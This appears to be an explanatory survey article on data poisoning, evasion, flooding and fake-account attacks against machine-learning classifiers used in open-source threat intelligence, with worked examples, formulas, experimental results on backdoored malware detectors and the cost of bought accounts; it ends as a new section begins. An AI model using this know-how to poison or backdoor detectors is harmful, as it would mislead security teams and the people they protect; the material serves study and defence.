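# Data poisoning and fake accounts as threats to AI models trained on open-source intelligence

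## What are these systems, and where does their training data come from?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts produce from publicly available information such as newspapers, broadcasts, company registers, web forums and social media. "Open source" here means that anyone may read the material, and is unrelated to open-source software. The practice is older than the internet. During the Second World War, for example, the United States set up a service to monitor foreign radio broadcasts. One large use of OSINT is cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use. Organisations gather it to guide their defence.

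There is far more public material than people can read, so security teams use machine learning for parts of the work. These programs infer from examples how to sort new material. Many of those examples come from the same public sources, and anyone who can publish there can try to plant false ones. This is called data poisoning, which means changing what a model learns by adding to or altering its training data.

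Intelligence work is usually described as a cycle. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023), a survey of language-processing methods, divides it into six stages. An organisation first plans what it needs to know, such as which threats concern the software it runs. It then collects raw data from public feeds, commercial providers and its own logs, and processes the data into a structured form. Next, it analyses the data for patterns and threats, and disseminates the findings as reports or alerts to the people who must act on them. In the last stage, feedback, those people judge whether the intelligence was useful, and the organisation adjusts the next round accordingly.

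Open-source intelligence systems use machine learning mostly in the processing and analysis stages. A program may group similar posts, extract product names from text, or assign each item to a category such as "threat" or "not a threat". A model that assigns categories is called a classifier. In the evaluation stage, analysts judge past alerts, and their verdicts can become new training examples.

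### Three systems and their labels

A classifier learns from labeled examples. The labels its makers treat as correct are called the ground truth, and their source varies a good deal between systems.

Dionísio, Alves and colleagues (2019), in *Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Deep Neural Networks*, built a system that finds security-related posts on Twitter (now X). They tested it using the computer infrastructure of a national power utility, a travel services provider and the cybersecurity department of a large company. The system collects posts from a chosen set of accounts, which can include security firms, researchers and hacker groups, and keeps only those that mention a product the organisation uses. A convolutional neural network, which learns to associate short runs of words with categories, then classifies these posts as relevant or irrelevant. A second network extracts details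 such as product names and version numbers from the relevant posts. Each training post was labelled by examining the post itself. The training sets were small, between 1,768 and 2,766 posts for each organisation, so a hundred planted posts would make up about 5% of the smallest. On posts from a later month, some from accounts absent from the training data, the best models found on average 94% of the relevant posts and correctly rejected 91% of the irrelevant ones.

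The second system predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. A vulnerability is a bug with security consequences, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Most vulnerabilities are never exploited, so a team that knew which ones would be could repair those first. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, collected every tweet they could find containing "CVE", the prefix for identifiers in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Between February 2014 and January 2015 they gathered 287,717 tweets with such an identifier, and after filtering they had 5,865 vulnerabilities to study. Each example in this system is a vulnerability rather than a post, and is described by the words people use about it, the number and pattern of the tweets, and entries in public vulnerability databases.

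The labels come from other sources. Sabottke and colleagues counted a vulnerability as exploited in the real world if the security company Symantec named it in the description of one of its attack signatures, the patterns its products use to recognise attacks. That gave 77 vulnerabilities, or 1.3% of the total. For the less demanding question of whether anyone had written demonstration code, they used ExploitDB, a collaborative public archive, and Microsoft's security advisories. Even without an adversary, some vulnerabilities are labelled "not exploited" only because Symantec didn't cover the product. Symantec sold no security product for Linux, so flaws in the Linux kernel were less likely to be counted as exploited, and 53% of the 77 concerned products from Microsoft and Adobe.

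The third system detects malicious domain names. Some malware uses an algorithm to generate thousands of web addresses for contacting its operators, so blocking any one address achieves little. *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016) describes a network that reads a domain name as a sequence of characters and predicts from the name alone whether such an algorithm produced it. It detects 90% of generated names, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless names. Malicious examples for this kind of detector can come from security researchers who take malware apart and run its algorithm. For harmless examples, developers commonly use a public ranking of the most visited websites. They label the listed sites harmless without inspecting each one, because a popular site is unlikely to be a malware address.

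Other detectors are trained on domain names assumed to be harmless because they are not on a blacklist. *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (2020) takes its malicious names from DGArchive, a blacklist of known generated domains, and labels names from network traffic as harmless if they pass some format checks and are not on that blacklist. A generated name from a malware family that the blacklist does not yet cover could therefore enter the training data labeled as harmless, even if no one tried to corrupt the data.

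### How to measure a classifier

Studies of these systems often report four measures. The table applies the average rates from Dionísio and colleagues' Twitter classifier to a hypothetical stream of 1,000 posts, 100 of which are relevant.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant posts | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Irrelevant posts | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, here 94 of 175, or 54%. Recall is the share of real items that the classifier flags, here 94 of 100, or 94%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.68. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or irrelevant items that the classifier flags, here 81 of 900, or 9%.

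Precision depends on how rare the relevant posts are, so it can be low even for a classifier with such good rates. In the researchers' test sets, 45% of the posts were relevant, and the same rates would give a precision of about 90%. An analyst watching a real stream may therefore see a much larger share of false alerts than the published figures suggest. If an attacker doubled the false positive rate to 18%, recall would stay at 94%, but precision in the table would fall to 37%, and nearly two in three alerts would be false.

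Rarity also makes plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, a poor measure in this field. On the data of Sabottke and colleagues, a model that labelled every vulnerability "not exploited" would be right 98.7% of the time but would never identify an exploited one. All of these measures depend on correct labels in the test data. If false labels get into both the training and test data, a damaged model can score well.

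### The path of one post

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) combines the designs of earlier systems into one general pipeline, which runs from collection through automated analysis, human validation and threat scoring to the use of the results. Alves, Bettini and colleagues, at the same laboratory in Lisbon, built a Twitter monitor called SYNAPSE that illustrates several of these steps (*Processing Tweets for Cybersecurity Threat Awareness*, 2019).

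Whoever writes a post controls its wording, its timing and the number of accounts that carry it. Whether a system collects the post depends on the system's design. The exploit predictor collected any tweet with the right keyword, so anyone could add to its data. SYNAPSE collects tweets only from accounts that analysts have chosen. In its evaluation, 80 such accounts produced over 195,000 tweets in a little more than eight months. To get a claim into SYNAPSE, an outsider must get an account onto the list, take over one that is already on it, or persuade the owner of a listed account to repeat the claim. Shafee and colleagues point out that a source that deserved trust when it was added to such a list may since have become inaccurate or been taken over by a malicious actor.

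A filter then keeps only posts that mention the organisation's own products, which a false post can pass by naming a popular web server. Next, the classifier converts the text into numbers and classifies it as security-related or not. Both SYNAPSE and the classifier of Dionísio and colleagues remove hyperlinks before this step, so the result depends on the post's wording and not on any evidence it links to. The classifier is trained to predict whether a post is "relevant". A well-written false report about a web server fits that label, and no step so far has checked whether the reported flaw exists.

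SYNAPSE now groups posts about the same threat and shows the analyst one representative from each group. Many clustering methods discard outliers, posts that resemble no others, but Alves and colleagues kept them because a lone post may be the first report of a new threat. This is sensible, but it also means a single unsupported claim can reach the analyst. If several accounts repeated the claim, its group would be larger and perhaps more convincing.

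An analyst then reviews the alert. An outsider can influence the analyst by making a post plausible, or by triggering so many alerts that the analyst has less time for each. If the analyst accepts the post, the system scores its severity and priority, and a false claim about how easily the flaw can be exploited may raise the score. The alert can then spread to other organisations through shared platforms.

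The final step is retraining. Shafee and colleagues note that in some systems, security teams judge the extracted items and the developers retrain the model on the results. Feeding a system's accepted outputs back into its training data is called a retraining loop. Because the analyst approved the false post as a threat, it is now a training example with that label.

### Poisoning, evasion and flooding

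The same post can serve quite different attacks. Evasion means misleading an already trained model with a crafted input. Shafee and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\arg\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathrm{Loss}(f(\hat{x}), y)$$

where *f* is the classifier, *y* is the correct label (1 for security-related, 0 for anything else), and the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from *y*. The attacker looks for a text *x̂* that makes this number as large as possible. The term suggests slipping past a guard, and in malware detection that is what happens: a harmful file passes as harmless. In threat intelligence the interesting case often runs the other way, with worthless text that passes as a threat.

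Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model itself, so the damage shows in later decisions, including those about posts the attacker never touched. Evasion can be a step towards poisoning, because in a retraining loop a false post must get past the classifier and the analyst before it reaches the training data. Shafee and colleagues accordingly rate poisoning as the attack that demands the most skill and persistence, and evasion as the one that requires the fewest resources.

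Flooding means sending so many false or redundant items that analysts and systems miss the real ones. Ten rewordings of a genuine report also take up an analyst's attention, even though each counts as a correct detection for the classifier.

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many fake identities to gain influence over a system. Attackers can use this method to carry out any of the attacks above. Fake accounts can make a false report look confirmed, supply the volume needed for a flood, or shift the statistics a model learns from, such as the number of users who mention a vulnerability.

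Much of the false material that reaches these models was not written to deceive them. Sabottke and colleagues observe that when a famous vulnerability is in the news, many people tweet about it without having anything useful to report about exploits, and those tweets still reach the model. Other false material is meant to deceive people. Shafee and colleagues describe scammers on web forums who advertise freshly stolen data that turns out to be invented or years old. News media repeat the claim, and it enters threat feeds, the shared streams of indicators to which defenders subscribe. These scammers want buyers' money and may not know that the classifier exists. A false example has the same effect on the model whatever the motive, but the motive matters to the defender because accidental errors do not adapt when the filter changes, while an attacker can study the filter and choose the examples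 that do the most harm.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), whose current edition dates from March 2025. It distinguishes poisoning, which takes place while a model is in training, from evasion, which takes place after deployment. It does not cover failures without an adversary. According to the publication, the first poisoning attacks targeted security software: systems that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008.

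The taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by three goals. An availability breakdown denies people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, possibly only for a few chosen inputs. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data, and has little to do with false posts. The taxonomy has no separate entry for flooding, which is closest to an availability breakdown, although much of its effect is to overload the analyst's attention.

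The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the data that the deployed model receives, control of the model, control of its source code, the ability to submit queries, and a "label limit", which marks whether the attacker can choose the labels of the planted examples. Someone who publishes false posts normally controls neither the model nor its code, but the first two capabilities come together because the same public stream supplies both the training examples and the later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks, which plant a weakness that makes a model err only when a chosen trigger is present, as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and deployment data. That condition is hard to meet with most systems, but if a system learns from a public stream and then watches it, an account whose posts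 the system collects may be enough.

The three example systems differ in how much an attacker can influence the labels in their training data. An attacker targeting the exploit predictor can add tweets about a vulnerability but cannot make Symantec write a signature for it. An attacker targeting the Twitter classifier has to fool whoever assigns the labels. An attacker targeting the third system faces little such restriction, because a domain that gets into a popularity ranking is automatically labeled "harmless". Sabottke and colleagues assume another restriction that applies more widely, which is that adversaries can add posts but cannot stop the victims of real attacks from reporting what they saw. The genuine evidence therefore stays in the data, however diluted.

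A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Shafee and colleagues list five things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the objective that training optimises, and the finished model's parameters. They call their own setting black-box because the attacker has direct access to none of these, but they assume the attacker can approximate the training data from public sources and guess the features and algorithm from common practice. Vassilev and colleagues list access to data with the same distribution as the training set as a typical gray-box assumption. Attackers can therefore learn something about a system trained on public data even if its operators keep the model secret.

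### Why openness cuts both ways

The main arguments for using open sources are speed and reach. Dionísio and colleagues found tweets that described vulnerabilities between 1 and 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database published them. Alves and colleagues examined a sample of alerts and found that half of the high-severity ones preceded the database, by eight days on average. On 24 August 2018, a Twitter user published an unpatched flaw in Windows, along with code that exploited it. The official disclosure followed on 9 September. When Dionísio and colleagues ran the tweet through their system, the system marked it as relevant and identified Windows as the product at risk.

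That tweet came from an individual outside any official channel, and a system that waited for official confirmation would have been more than two weeks late. Collecting only from trusted accounts lowers the risk of false reports, but it also makes the system less likely to catch a warning like this one. Sabottke and colleagues accepted tweets from everybody. They treated poisoning as a realistic threat from the start because Twitter was "an open and free service", and they tested their predictor against simulated attackers.

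The research data is also open. Dionísio and colleagues released their labelled tweets, so other researchers can repeat and compare experiments. Shafee and colleagues used a later version of that collection, with 31,281 tweets, to generate the false reports they attacked the classifier with.

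## How do false examples change what a classifier learns?

To train a classifier, a program tries different settings for the model and keeps those that give the smallest errors on the training examples. Anyone who changes the examples can therefore change which settings the program keeps. The effect is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### One word and 1,125 posts

Suppose a model estimates whether a post is about an exploited vulnerability by checking only for the word "exploit". Its training data contain 1,000 posts. The word appears in 60 of the 100 posts about exploited vulnerabilities and in 90 of the 900 posts about unexploited ones. An attacker then publishes 1,125 more posts that contain the word but are about unexploited vulnerabilities.

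| | With "exploit" | Without "exploit" |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on exploited flaws | 60 | 40 |
| Genuine posts on unexploited flaws | 90 | 810 |
| Attacker's posts on unexploited flaws | 1,125 | 0 |
| Share on exploited flaws, before the attack | 60/150 = 40% | 40/850 = 4.7% |
| Share on exploited flaws, after the attack | 60/1,275 = 4.7% | 40/850 = 4.7% |

Before the attack, a post with the word was 8.5 times as likely to concern an exploited flaw as a post without it, so a busy team would have looked at the flaws in those posts first. Afterwards, both groups have the new base rate of 100 in 2,125, so the word no longer helps the model identify exploited flaws. The attacker deleted no posts and changed no labels, and the added posts are labeled correctly because the flaws they discuss are unexploited.

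This attack takes many posts, enough to make up 53% of the final data. But the first posts do the most damage, and 150 would be enough to cut the figure from 40% to 20%. An attacker who added more than 1,125 would turn the word into evidence against exploitation.

Researchers used the same mechanism against SpamBayes, an email filter that scores messages by their words. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how the attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. These messages enter the training data correctly labelled as spam, so the filter gives the ordinary words a higher spam score and starts to block legitimate mail. Sabottke and colleagues simulated a related attack on their exploit predictor, in which fake accounts copied the word statistics of genuine tweets.

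### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The developers choose the model's settings to fit the data, and the attacker chooses part of the data with that in mind. Researchers call this a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation. In general form it is

$$\max_{P \in S} \; A\big(\hat{\theta}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta}(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in C \cup P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

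The right-hand part describes ordinary training. *C* is the set of clean examples, *P* is the set of poisoned ones, and *C* ∪ *P* is the two combined. Each example pairs an input *x*, such as a post, with a label *y*. *f* with the subscript *θ* is the classifier with adjustable parameters *θ*, and *ℓ* is the loss on one example. Training returns *θ̂*, the parameters that minimize the total loss over all the examples; "arg min" means the value at which the minimum occurs.

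In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for the poisoned set *P* that makes *A* as large as possible after training. *A* is the attacker's own loss function, which measures the damage done by the trained model. *S* contains every poisoned set the attacker could produce, given limits such as the number of accounts or the length of a post.

In the word-count example, the only parameter that changes is *q*, the probability the model assigns to a post with the word. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the attacker adds *m* posts, the total loss on posts with the word is

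$$-60 \ln q \; - \; (90 + m) \ln (1 - q)$$

This is smallest at *q* = 60/(150 + *m*), the proportion in the table. The model's average loss *A* on the 150 genuine posts with the word rises from 0.67 to 1.25 as *m* goes from 0 to 1,125.

Larger models have no such formula. In principle, the attacker has to train a model on each candidate set to find out how much damage that set does. Calculus can replace some of this work, but *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), a paper on poisoning linear classifiers, points out that an exact solution requires inverting the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

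Attackers therefore approximate the best *P*. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes a method that alters training images so that each training step on them also moves the model towards the attacker's goal. According to Goldblum and colleagues, this method produced the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image collection. Failing to find the best *P* is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an approximation may do enough harm.

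### General damage, one chosen error, or a trigger

Different choices of *A* give different types of poisoning. In an availability attack, *A* is the average loss on ordinary inputs, and the attacker wants as many errors as possible. A malware detector damaged this way might flag so many harmless files that its users switch it off.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular error, such as a low score for the one vulnerability they plan to use. They choose the wrong label in advance and minimise the model's loss for that label. Training also minimises a loss, so *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as a min-min problem. In *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments*, Suciu (2021) designed availability and targeted attacks on an exploit predictor. He describes targeted attacks in which correctly labelled poison examples shift the boundary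 between the model's two categories until the target falls on the wrong side, while other inputs remain on the correct side.

In a backdoor attack on a malware detector, the trigger might be an unusual combination of properties in a file. The attacker doesn't need to decide in advance which files should pass as harmless, because they can add the trigger later. They want the model to behave normally on files without the trigger, because a fall in overall accuracy could prompt an investigation.

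A developer who tests the model on trustworthy data has a good chance of noticing an availability attack. The same test can miss a targeted attack or a backdoor, because the test data probably contain neither the target nor the trigger.

### Does the attacker control the labels?

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of existing examples, which can require far fewer changes than adding new ones. In the word-count example, relabelling 53 of the 60 posts as "unexploited" would have the same effect as publishing 1,125 new posts. The label "exploited" would remain on 7 of the 150 posts with the word and 47 of all 1,000 posts, or 4.7% of each group.

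Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish random label flips, which lower accuracy across all categories, from directed flips, which are meant to cause errors in one category. They cite an experiment by Paudice and colleagues that chose the flips by optimisation. Classification error rose by a factor of 6.0 on images of handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam data and 2.8 on breast cancer data. The attacker knew the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss function, so these figures are close to a worst case.

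In clean-label poisoning, the attacker never touches the labels. They supply examples and leave the labelling to the defender, as in the word-count attack. For images, one method starts from an example *b* in the category the attacker wants and a target *t* that the model should misclassify, and solves

$$\arg\min_{x} \; \lVert g(x) - g(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

Here *g* converts an image into the model's internal description of it, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The *β* term keeps the new image *x* close to *b*, so a human labeller gives it *b*'s label. The other term moves the internal description of *x* close to that of *t*. After training on enough such images, the model tends to give *t* the label of *b* too. Goldblum and colleagues note that these attacks often fail when the attacker doesn't know the model's design.

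Much of the evidence on poisoning comes from images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years and focused mostly on computer vision. Small changes to pixels can be invisible, but a careless change to a program can stop it from running, and a changed word in a post is visible to anyone who reads it.

### The Kearns and Li bound

How much poisoned data a model can withstand depends on the model and the attacker, but no training method can exceed a certain limit. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that requests examples one at a time. Each time, with a fixed probability, an adversary replaces the example with anything they like. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the current state of the learning program.

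Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error below *ε* for every distribution of genuine examples only if the malicious share of its training examples is below *ε*/(1 + *ε*). For an error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. The result holds for all but trivial sets of possible rules.

The proof constructs two situations in which the learner receives the same data. Suppose that in the first, posts with the phrase "working code" concern exploited flaws and posts with "crash log" concern unexploited ones. Of 2,000 genuine posts labelled "exploited", 100 contain "working code" and the rest contain neither phrase. The adversary adds 100 posts with "crash log" and the same label. In the second, the phrases have the opposite meanings, so 100 of the genuine posts contain "crash log" and the adversary adds 100 with "working code". In both situations, the learner receives 100 "exploited"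 posts with each phrase and 1,900 with neither. The adversary does the same among the posts labelled "unexploited".

The data are the same whichever meaning is right, so the learner cannot determine which one is. Any rule it adopts will misclassify 5% of the genuine posts in at least one category under at least one of the meanings. The adversary supplied 100 of every 2,100 posts, or 4.8%.

Collecting more data does not help, because the number of false examples grows with the sample. The abstract of *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* describes this limit as well known and independent of sample size. Random labeling mistakes are far less harmful. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many learning methods can still reach high accuracy when each label has the same independent chance of being wrong,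 as long as that chance is clearly below one half.

Kearns and Li also proved that if the share of malicious examples is below *ε*/4, or 1.25% for a 5% target error, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample will reach the desired accuracy with high probability. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

Blanc and colleagues compared this adversary with a stronger one, who sees the whole dataset and chooses which genuine examples to overwrite. They found that the stronger adversary does essentially no more damage to efficient learners that must work on any distribution. When the distribution is fixed, the gap between the two adversaries can be arbitrarily large for some learning problems, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Someone who can only add posts to a public stream is closer to the weaker adversary, because they cannot remove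 the most informative genuine posts.

The Kearns and Li bound limits what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, so a system with 4.8% poisoned data will not necessarily make 5% errors. The proof assumes an all-knowing adversary and a distribution of posts designed for the purpose, and a real attacker who has to guess at the training data may do much less damage. The bound also applies to error rates over whole categories and doesn't identify which inputs the model gets wrong, so a detector that is right on 99.9% of files could still miss the most important one.

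Theoretical results on targeted attacks are less reassuring for the defender. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) cites an earlier proof by Hanneke and colleagues that, even with small amounts of poison, an adversary can force an error close to 100% on any learner that makes no random choices. For learners that use randomness, the paper shows that the lowest achievable excess error (the error above that of the best available rule) grows roughly as √(*dη*), where *η* is the poisoned share and *d* measures how varied the model's possible rules are. Because of the square root, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size would reduce this excess error only to about a tenth.

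### Backdoors in malware detectors

Security companies often train malware detectors on files from platforms where anyone can submit samples. Several antivirus engines scan each file, and their verdicts determine its label. An attacker can't control those engines but can choose which files to submit. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tested whether choosing the files is enough to plant a backdoor.

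In their design, the attacker takes harmless programs, gives them all the same combination of feature values, and submits them. The engines correctly label the files harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker later gives malware the same combination. To choose it, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards "malware" or "harmless". One strategy picks influential features with values that count only weakly towards either label. Another, called "combined", copies a pattern already common in harmless files, so that the poisoned files blend in.

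The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. The researchers poisoned 6,000 files, or 1%, and attacked two detectors, a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They then measured what percentage of marked malware the poisoned detector still caught. They counted only malware that a clean detector had recognised, so the rate before poisoning is always 100%.

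| Attacker's position | Detector | Share poisoned | Marked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can set any feature | LightGBM | 1% | under 3% |
| Can set 17 features, conspicuous mark | LightGBM | 1% | 56% |
| Can set 17 features, blended mark | LightGBM | 1% | 83% |
| As above, with a substitute model and a fifth of the data | LightGBM | 1% | about 89% |
| PDF files, limited features | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
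| Android apps, limited features | Linear classifier | 2% | 43% |

The top result needed a mark of only eight features. Poisoning 0.25% of the training data was enough to make the detector do worse than random guessing on marked malware. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average, and the false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a routine test would have shown almost no change. The neural network was harder to attack and required larger marks, but it caught less than 1% of the malware marked with 128 features.

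The attacker in the top row could set features at will. This isn't possible with real programs, because many features depend on one another or on the program's code. Severi and colleagues found 17 features they could change in working Windows files, and attacks using only those features gave the weaker results in the next three rows. They also ran samples of the altered files in an isolated environment. Every successfully marked harmless program kept its harmless label, but only 61–66% of the marked malware still did what it was built to do.

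The mark that hid malware more effectively was also easier to filter out. A filter called an isolation forest, which looks for examples unlike the rest, removed all 6,000 poisoned files with the conspicuous mark, but also removed about 11,000 genuine harmless files. The retrained LightGBM detector then caught 99% of marked malware. The same filter found only 204 of the 6,000 files with the blended mark, but under realistic limits that mark hid just 17% of malware from LightGBM even without filtering. The filter worked only because the researchers assumed the defender knew that the attacker would choose important features. When applied to all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

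The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the labels, but it's less clear how large a real attack would have to be. According to the researchers, companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files. One per cent of that would be at least 100,000 poisoned programs, and companies may add vetted files of their own, which would reduce the poisoned share further. The attacker also had to know which features the detector uses. The study did not test detectors that combine such features with observations of a running program.

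*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) proposes a selective backdoor against malware classifiers. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (2023), Tian, Qiu and colleagues tested eight existing backdoor defences, with disappointing results. They proposed compressing part of the feature space, which made the models more robust and some of the failed defences effective.

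## What can an attacker with fake accounts do, and at what cost?

Severi and colleagues had to alter thousands of files to poison malware detectors, but an attacker who targets a system trained on social media needs only text and accounts to publish it. In 2015, Sabottke and colleagues ran an early direct test of this threat on their own exploit predictor and looked up what the accounts would cost.

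### The exploit predictor before an attack

About 32,000 users posted the 287,717 tweets in the study, and most of them discussed the same few vulnerabilities. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, drew more than 25,000 tweets. The median vulnerability drew 14, and 90% drew fewer than 50. Nearly half of the 77 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited also drew fewer than 50. For most vulnerabilities, a few dozen fake tweets would therefore outnumber the genuine ones.

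The predictor describes each vulnerability by 67 numbers. Thirty-one measure how often certain words appear in tweets about it, and 12 describe the traffic, such as the number of retweets and the average age of the accounts. The other 24 come from outside Twitter. Seven are from CVSS, the standard severity score for vulnerabilities, and 17 are from public vulnerability databases.

To choose the words, Sabottke and colleagues started with 1,000 candidates and calculated the mutual information between each word and the label:

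$$MI(Y,X) = \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p(x,y) \, \ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *X* is the value of the feature, *Y* is "exploited" or "not exploited", and *p* is the frequency of a value or pair of values in the data. The result is zero if the feature carries no information about the label. In the word-count example from the previous section, "exploit" scores 0.063 before the attack, and the attacker's 1,125 posts reduce its score to zero. In the real data, "exploit" scored highest of the chosen words, at only 0.0026. No feature could score much higher than 0.07, because so few of the vulnerabilities were exploited.

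The researchers dropped every word below 0.0001 and removed a few more by hand because they referred to individual famous flaws. An attacker could repeat the whole calculation, since the tweets and labels are public.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each of the 67 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the vulnerability if the sum passes a threshold. Sabottke and colleagues cared more about precision than recall, because a security team would use the predictor to decide what to repair first. The severity score alone never reached 9% precision. In a simulation that fed tweets to the predictor one at a time, they chose a setting with 45% precision, which flagged exploited vulnerabilities a median of two days before Symantec had a signature. The predictor flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet, while the first known attacks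 came 21 hours after disclosure. For about a fifth of the exploited vulnerabilities, no early warning was possible because the first tweet came after the signature.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers had only a year of data, so they mostly mixed earlier and later vulnerabilities in the training and test sets, whereas a working system has to predict from past data alone.

### Three simulated attackers

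Sabottke and colleagues then added fake tweets to both the training and test data, as would happen on a live stream. They simulated three attackers with increasing knowledge and resources.

The weakest attacker, the "blabbering" adversary, knows nothing about the predictor and tweets random vulnerability identifiers with random security words. The "word copycat" knows the features and the labels, and repeatedly picks one exploited and one unexploited vulnerability and posts tweets until the two have nearly the same word statistics. The "full copycat" also gives the fake accounts realistic numbers of friends, followers and posts. The researchers assumed that even this attacker couldn't change an account's creation date or get Twitter's verification mark.

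| Attacker | What the fake accounts imitate | Average precision under attack | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blabbering | Nothing | At least 50% | At most 1 |
| Word copycat | Words and number of tweets | Falls towards 30% | About 2.3 |
| Full copycat | Also friends, followers and posting counts | About 20% | About 4 |

The blabbering attacker failed to push precision below 50% even with a million tweets, or 78% of the combined data. The full copycat needed just over 300,000, slightly more than the number of genuine tweets. At 20% precision the predictor was still more than twice as precise as the severity score, which Sabottke and colleagues attribute to the features from outside Twitter.

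They reported the damage from these attacks only as lost precision. An attacker who makes exploited vulnerabilities resemble unexploited ones could also cause the predictor to miss some that were exploited, which may be the more serious harm. The 20% can't be subtracted from the 45% in the earlier simulation because that simulation used a different procedure.

In *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics*, a summary for general readers, Dumitraș describes the damage from the first two attackers as limited. That is fair for the blabbering attacker but understates the damage from the word copycat, who leaves an analyst with more than two false alerts for each correct one.

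### The price in 2015

On 16 February 2015, one website had about 15,000 Twitter accounts for sale at $17 per thousand, so the whole stock would have cost about $255. Sabottke and colleagues put the base cost of a simple attack at less than $300.

An account that tweets constantly about vulnerabilities is easy to spot, because fewer than 1,000 of the genuine users posted more than 20 such tweets in a year. The researchers assumed that an attacker would send only 20 to 50 tweets from each account, which still adds up to 300,000 to 750,000 from 15,000 accounts. This limit hides individual accounts better than the group, because 15,000 new accounts would increase the number of users who discuss vulnerability identifiers by almost half, and all of them would be unusually active.

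Sabottke and colleagues identified two limits on the attacker. The first is that genuine tweets stay in the data. The second is that accounts sold in bulk have few friends and followers, so a simple check of user profiles could filter them out. The $255 is therefore enough for the word copycat attack at best, and only if the defender doesn't check profiles. Sabottke and colleagues gave no price for the more convincing accounts used by the full copycat, the attacker that did the most damage.

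### The same attacks on a larger predictor

Suciu, who co-wrote the 2015 study, repeated the noise and full-copycat attacks in his 2021 dissertation and got very different results for random noise. His new predictor used 1.4 million tweets on 52,551 vulnerabilities, posted by about 139,000 users over five years. Attackers had exploited 3.6% of these vulnerabilities, according to six combined sources. When it was not under attack, the predictor detected exploits a median of five days earlier than a commercial security product.

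Suciu measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited, here roughly 0.04.

Ten thousand random tweets, 0.7% of the collection, reduced the predictor's score from 0.35 to 0.20. If each account were capped at 10 to 20 tweets, as Suciu considered, an attacker would need 500 to 1,000 accounts to post that many. The accounts would cost $80 to $160 at the price he found in August 2021.

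The reason is that the new predictor records only whether each of more than 1,000 words appears in any tweet about a vulnerability. A single fake tweet is therefore enough to associate an unexploited vulnerability with a word that suggests exploitation, however many genuine tweets there are. The 2015 predictor counted the tweets containing each word, so one more made little difference. Its apparent robustness to noise thus depended on a design choice that another developer might not make. Suciu suggests features that reflect how often a word occurs, but warns that these would only raise the number of tweets the attacker needs.

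The copycat attacker made the Twitter features useless, and performance fell close to that of predictors that don't use Twitter. A test on trustworthy data would reveal this drop.

### Hiding a single vulnerability

An attacker with a new exploit gains more by hiding one vulnerability than by ruining the whole predictor. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested a targeted attack of this kind, called StingRay.

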